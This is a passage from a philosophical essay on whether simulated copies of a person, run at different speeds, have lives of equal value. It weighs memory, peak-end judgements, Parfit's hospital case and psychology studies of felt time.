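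Some desires are also about clock time. If Simone wanted to live for 80 calendar years, a copy whose run ends in an hour does not get what she wants, though she will never know it. St. Jules allows that people might want the timing of their experiences to match outside events, and he is inclined to give this preference weight even though he finds it odd. A commenter on Kalish's thesis cared about clock time as well as subjective time for a more practical reason, that losing clock time would mean losing chances to change the world. That reason would not apply to Simone's copies, who cannot affect anything outside the simulation however long it runs.

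## What might make the intuition misleading?

Someone can reject every argument for the equal-value claim and still find it obvious that the speed of a run makes no difference to the person in it. A strong intuition may be evidence even without an argument behind it, as with most people's belief that pain is bad. But an intuition is weaker evidence if people would have it whether or not it was true. Memory, vague concepts and habits of judgement could each produce the intuition about Simone's copies even if it were false. Psychologists have mostly studied ordinary pains and short tasks, so applying their results to simulated lives is an extrapolation.

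### Three games in an arcade

People often judge an experience by looking back on it, and Simone's copies all have the same memories, however long their lives took by the clock. A reader who imagines looking back from the end of each life will find no difference, and might conclude that the lives are equally good even if clock time matters.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* contains a set of cases that separate living through many years from remembering them. Kalish adapts them from a game in the television comedy *Rick and Morty*. A player lives for what seems like decades, then wakes in an arcade a few minutes later as someone lifts off the headset and asks for a turn. Kalish compares this game with two others:

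| Game | Clock time | What the player goes through | What the player remembers on waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A few minutes | Decades of life, in a brain that runs much faster | Decades |
| B | A few minutes | A few ordinary minutes | A few minutes |
| C | A few minutes | A few ordinary minutes, with implanted memories of decades | Decades |

Kalish expects game A to seem far more important to the player's well-being than either of the other two games. If it does, that judgement can't come only from how things seem at the end, because players of games A and C wake with the same memories.

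This counts against the memory explanation but gives the felt-duration view little support. The player of game A really goes through friendships, decisions and losses, while the player of game C has false memories of them. Someone could care about that difference without thinking that felt duration matters. Kalish's three games all take the same clock time, so we can't tell from them whether stretching game A over decades would make it better or worse. To test the equal-value claim, we would need a fourth game in which the player lives the same decades at ordinary speed.

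Kalish also notices a difficulty for the intuition about game A. Someone who goes by clock time can agree that every moment of the game happened and felt exactly as the player says, and dispute only how much each moment adds to the total. The player's sense of having lived for decades seems to depend on how, at each moment, the player experiences the moments before and after it, which makes it look uncomfortably like the implanted memories in game C.

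Kalish tried to avoid this difficulty by looking forward instead of back, and imagined having to live through everyone's life in turn. Kalish would care about the subjective length of those lives, but concluded that this only changes the question to why caring about that length is reasonable.

### Surgery with an amnesia drug

Another of Kalish's cases supports Lee's point that forgetting a pain does not make it harmless. A hospital has run out of anaesthetic, so the doctors offer to immobilise the patient during an agonising operation and give her a drug that makes her forget it. Kalish thinks the prospect of forgetting would be little comfort to her beforehand, even if she knew the operation would leave no trauma. Kalish adds that nobody can look back on a life after dying, yet death does not cancel the good and bad things in it.

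The drug could also be used to test the memory explanation more directly, though Kalish does not use it this way. If the arcade erased all memory of games A and B as the players left, decades of misery in game A would still seem far worse than a few miserable minutes in game B. So the judgement does not depend on what players remember at the end. It could still depend on what they remember during the game, because the player of game A spends much of it looking back on years of misery.

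### What do people mean when they say that time flew?

Mogensen suspects that the idea of felt duration is so vague that something unimportant can seem important when it is called felt duration. One of his reasons comes from a 2014 chapter in which John Wearden and colleagues argue that people who say time flew are often only inferring it from a clock.

In a study by Wearden and colleagues at Liverpool John Moores University, described in The Psychologist, students reported occasions in everyday life when time had seemed distorted. The researchers encouraged them to discuss one that involved drugs or alcohol. Such reports are good evidence of how people talk about time afterwards, but weaker evidence of what they felt during the event.

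In *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments*, Droit-Volet and Wearden (2016) used smartphones to collect people's impressions of time in the moment. The phones alerted 14 students and 13 people in their late sixties or early seventies eight times a day for five weekdays. After each alert, participants estimated the lengths of three tones, none longer than 1.65 seconds, then tried to produce tones of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds by pressing the screen. Finally, they rated how fast time was passing compared with the clock, from 1 (much slower) to 7 (much faster).

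Participants' moods predicted how fast time seemed to be passing, but their estimates and the tones they produced did not. Among the students, each extra point of happiness on a seven-point scale went with a rating about 0.28 points faster, and each extra point of sadness with one about 0.23 points slower. The older group showed smaller effects in the same directions.

This is a limited test, because how fast an afternoon seems to pass may have little to do with how long a one-second tone seems to last. In *The explicit judgment of long durations of several minutes in everyday life*, Droit-Volet, Monceau and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate periods of 2 to 32 minutes. Awareness of time's passage seemed to play a crucial role in their estimates. Judgements of duration and of time's passage can also agree over very short periods. In *How does it feel?*, Bratzke and Hansen (2023) asked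 people to compare numbers with 45 as quickly as they could. When the comparison was harder, people thought they had taken longer and also felt time pass more slowly.

Other experiments suggest that people's reports reflect boredom or surprise. *Dispositional Mindfulness and Subjective Time in Healthy Individuals* found that time seemed to pass more slowly when the empty intervals in a task lasted 16 seconds instead of 4, although people then underestimated durations. The paper attributes the feeling to boredom. In *Passage of Time Judgments Is Relative to Temporal Expectation*, Tanaka and Yotsumoto (2017) misled people about how long a memory task would last, which changed how fast time seemed to have passed.

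Some experiences of altered speed are harder to explain as inferences from a clock. *Fast feelers* cites a review of 84 medical case reports of time distortion, including 33 in which events seemed sped up and 16 in which they seemed slowed down. People who are merely bored do not see others moving abnormally slowly. So "time went slowly" can describe a mood, a mistaken expectation or a change in perception, and these may not matter to welfare in the same way.

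This ambiguity could mislead people about pain in particular. Mogensen cites evidence that pain makes time seem to drag. If more intense pains have a stronger effect, people will learn to associate pains that feel long with especially bad pains. They would then have a reason to believe that felt duration matters, even if only intensity makes a pain worse. This is only a conjecture, but it shows why a fair test has to hold intensity fixed.

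Doubts about these reports don't directly undermine the equal-value claim, which isn't about how fast time seems to pass. Every copy of Simone is bored during the same lessons and surprised by the same clocks. The doubts are a bigger problem for the claim that felt duration explains why the runs are equal, since that explanation requires a clear account of what felt duration is. Cognitivism is one such account, but Mogensen finds that felt duration seems unimportant if cognitivism is true.

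In *Time is all you've got*, an interview with Loveday and Sutton (2012), Wearden said that people are surprisingly accurate at judging how long things last, at least in a relative sense, and that nobody is as bad at timing as amnesiacs are at remembering. The difficulty is in saying what the feeling of time's passage is.

### Why people chose the longer pain

People sometimes ignore duration even when they have judged it correctly. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which 32 male students put one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they put the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C. The order of the trials varied. The researchers then asked each student which trial he would rather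 repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and 30 more seconds of discomfort. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen as the water warmed, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 students split almost evenly. The students had rated their discomfort continuously during the trials, which might have drawn their attention to particular moments, so the researchers repeated the experiment without the ratings. Twenty-four of 37 people then chose the longer trial.

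Most of the original students could say correctly which trial had lasted longer, but this knowledge had little to do with their choices. Kahneman and colleagues attribute the choices to a peak-and-end pattern. When people look back on an unpleasant episode, they judge it largely by its worst moment and its last moment. In an earlier study, people read ratings of someone else's discomfort, recorded every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. Treating the peak and the end as equally important gives these results for two of the series:

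| Ratings | Length | Average of peak and end | Total over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 minutes | (8 + 8)/2 = 8 | (2 + 5 + 8) × 5 = 75 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 20 minutes | (8 + 4)/2 = 6 | (2 + 5 + 8 + 4) × 5 = 95 |

The second series contains more pain, but people judged it much less unpleasant. Across all the series, the peak and the end accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, and duration for only another 3 per cent. Duration also made no significant difference to how patients later judged their colonoscopies, which lasted between 4 and 69 minutes.

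Like the people who read the ratings, readers of Simone's case have to judge someone else's experience from a description. If they judge her life by its peak and its end, they will judge all the runs to be equally good, because every run has the same peak and end. They would do so even if clock time mattered and they fully understood that one run takes an hour and another takes decades.

But this explanation also predicts judgements that people do not make. A second of constant agony and a year of it have the same peak and the same end, yet almost everyone thinks the year is worse. And the longer cold-water trial was longer by the clock and presumably felt longer too. The students who chose it neglected both kinds of duration, so their choices don't show why people would care about felt duration and ignore clock time.

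Judging an episode after it ends is also different from deciding what matters. Kahneman and colleagues regard the choice of the longer trial as a mistake. They doubt that the students would have kept their hands in the water if someone had offered a towel after 60 seconds. Lee argues that most people would accept on reflection that adding something bad to the end of an experience can't improve it. Lee cites a 1999 study by Read and Loewenstein in which people considered painful experiences in advance and valued avoiding them in proportion to how long they would last.

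Doctors could use the peak-and-end pattern by adding some milder pain to the end of a procedure, so that patients remember it as less bad. In *Preferring more pain to less*, Perrett (1999) asks whether they should, and argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma, though they might upset some of our unexamined assumptions about pain.

### An hour to remember or ten hours to forget

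Judgements about pain also depend on whether it lies in the past or the future. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined waking in hospital with no memory of the previous few hours. A nurse does not know whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. Parfit thought people would hope they had already had the ten hours, although this would mean more pain over their whole lives.

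Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, adapted this case to compare how people value pain with how they value memories of it. They asked 325 people to imagine needing one of two treatments. One involves an hour of intense pain that the patient remembers after a night's sleep, and the other involves ten hours of equally intense pain that the patient never remembers. Some imagined the treatment was still to come, and others imagined it was already over.

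When the treatment was in the future, only 19 of 163 people preferred the ten forgotten hours. This supports Kalish's judgement about the operation without anaesthetic, since most people did not think forgetting made nine extra hours of pain worthwhile. The preference was more common when the treatment was in the past. Of the people asked which treatment they hoped to hear they had received, 33 of 81 chose the ten forgotten hours. Of those asked which patient they would rather be, 22 of 81 did.

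In a second experiment, 89 people considered only past treatments and could say that they had no preference. Forty-two preferred the remembered hour, 29 preferred the ten forgotten hours and 18 were indifferent. Asked for their main reason, ten of the 29 said that, in some sense, pain they couldn't remember hadn't happened to them.

These results suggest that readers' judgement of a simulated life could depend on whether they imagine it as already over or still ahead of them. Readers who picture it as over may care more about its memories, which are the same in every run, while those who expect to live through it may think more about how long its pains will last. The question is how good the whole life is for Simone's copy, so neither position is obviously better for judging it.

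The evidence doesn't show whether people have felt or clock duration in mind when they look ahead, because in Shardlow and colleagues' experiments ten hours of pain would presumably feel about ten times as long as one hour. People may also have been trying to avoid dread, or harm from the longer treatment, although the instructions said that neither treatment was riskier. To find out whether people's standpoint affects the equal-value claim, researchers would have to ask about pains whose felt and clock lengths differ, both before and after the pain.

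### What happens when we change the details?

Mogensen calls the case of Simone's copies an intuition pump, a story that makes a conclusion seem obvious without proving it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the term in 1980, in a reply to John Searle's Chinese room argument. Dennett thought that some intuition pumps were valuable and others misleading. Following the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, he recommended changing each detail of a story to see whether the intuition survives.

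If a copy of Simone runs 1 per cent faster than she does, the objective-duration view implies that the copy's pains are about 1 per cent less bad, which few people would find absurd. The view seems absurd when the copy feels ten minutes of agony in less than a millisecond. But nobody can picture agony that brief, so readers probably picture ten ordinary minutes of it and add the thought that it happens very quickly. The pain they picture is equally bad at every speed, so they would judge the runs to be equal even if speed mattered. A defender of the equal-value claim can answer that this is the right picture to have, because it shows what the agony is like for the copy.

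If readers imagine a slow run as a fast run with many tiny pauses, they may judge it no better or worse than the fast run because they think the pauses add no experience. To rule this out, we can suppose that the signals themselves travel more slowly and the processor never waits. If readers still judge the two runs equally good or bad, their judgement doesn't depend on imagining pauses.

Removing memory and variety has a larger effect. Suppose a mind with almost no memory is in constant pain for one second at ordinary speed, or for two seconds at half speed. The claim that these two pains are equally bad is much less obvious than the same claim about two runs of Simone's life. The slowed-down pain is also hard to tell apart from an ordinary two-second pain, which seems worse than a one-second pain.

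One possible reason is that a varied life gives readers events to count as well as time. They can see that a slow copy goes to the same school, has the same headaches and thinks the same thoughts as a fast one. A constant pain has no events to count, so they fall back on the number of seconds in the description. If so, the judgement about Simone depends on how much happens in her life. This could be because events really determine how much good or bad a life contains, or only because they are easier to picture than speeds.

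### Should we also doubt that two seconds of pain are worse than one?

A defender of felt duration can raise these doubts about Mogensen's objection to the argument from indistinguishability, which depends on the judgement that a two-second uniform pain is worse than a one-second uniform pain. People learned to make such judgements in ordinary life, where a pain that lasts longer by the clock nearly always feels longer too. Pains can last from a second to several days, a range of more than a hundred thousand to one. Even if time sometimes seems to pass at half its usual speed, the pain that lasts longer by the clock will usually feel longer.

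Ordinary experience therefore cannot show whether the two-second pain is worse because of the extra clock time, the extra felt time or the extra brain activity. Peak-and-end judgements don't help either, because by those judgements the two pains would be equally bad. If we distrust the judgement about Simone's copies because it might come from a habit formed in ordinary cases, we seem to have the same reason to distrust the judgement that the two-second pain is worse.

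Mogensen's judgement has one advantage over the judgement about Simone. If the mind runs at ordinary speed in both of his cases, he is asking people to compare two lengths of pain at a single speed, as they have done all their lives. Habits of judgement are usually more reliable in the conditions in which people formed them, and nobody has ever compared a life that takes an hour with the same life spread over decades. But a mind that exists for only a second and remembers almost nothing is also far from ordinary, and Mogensen does not say how fast its machinery runs. If the two-second pain might be the one-second pain in slow motion, judging it to be worse goes as far beyond ordinary experience as the judgement about Simone.
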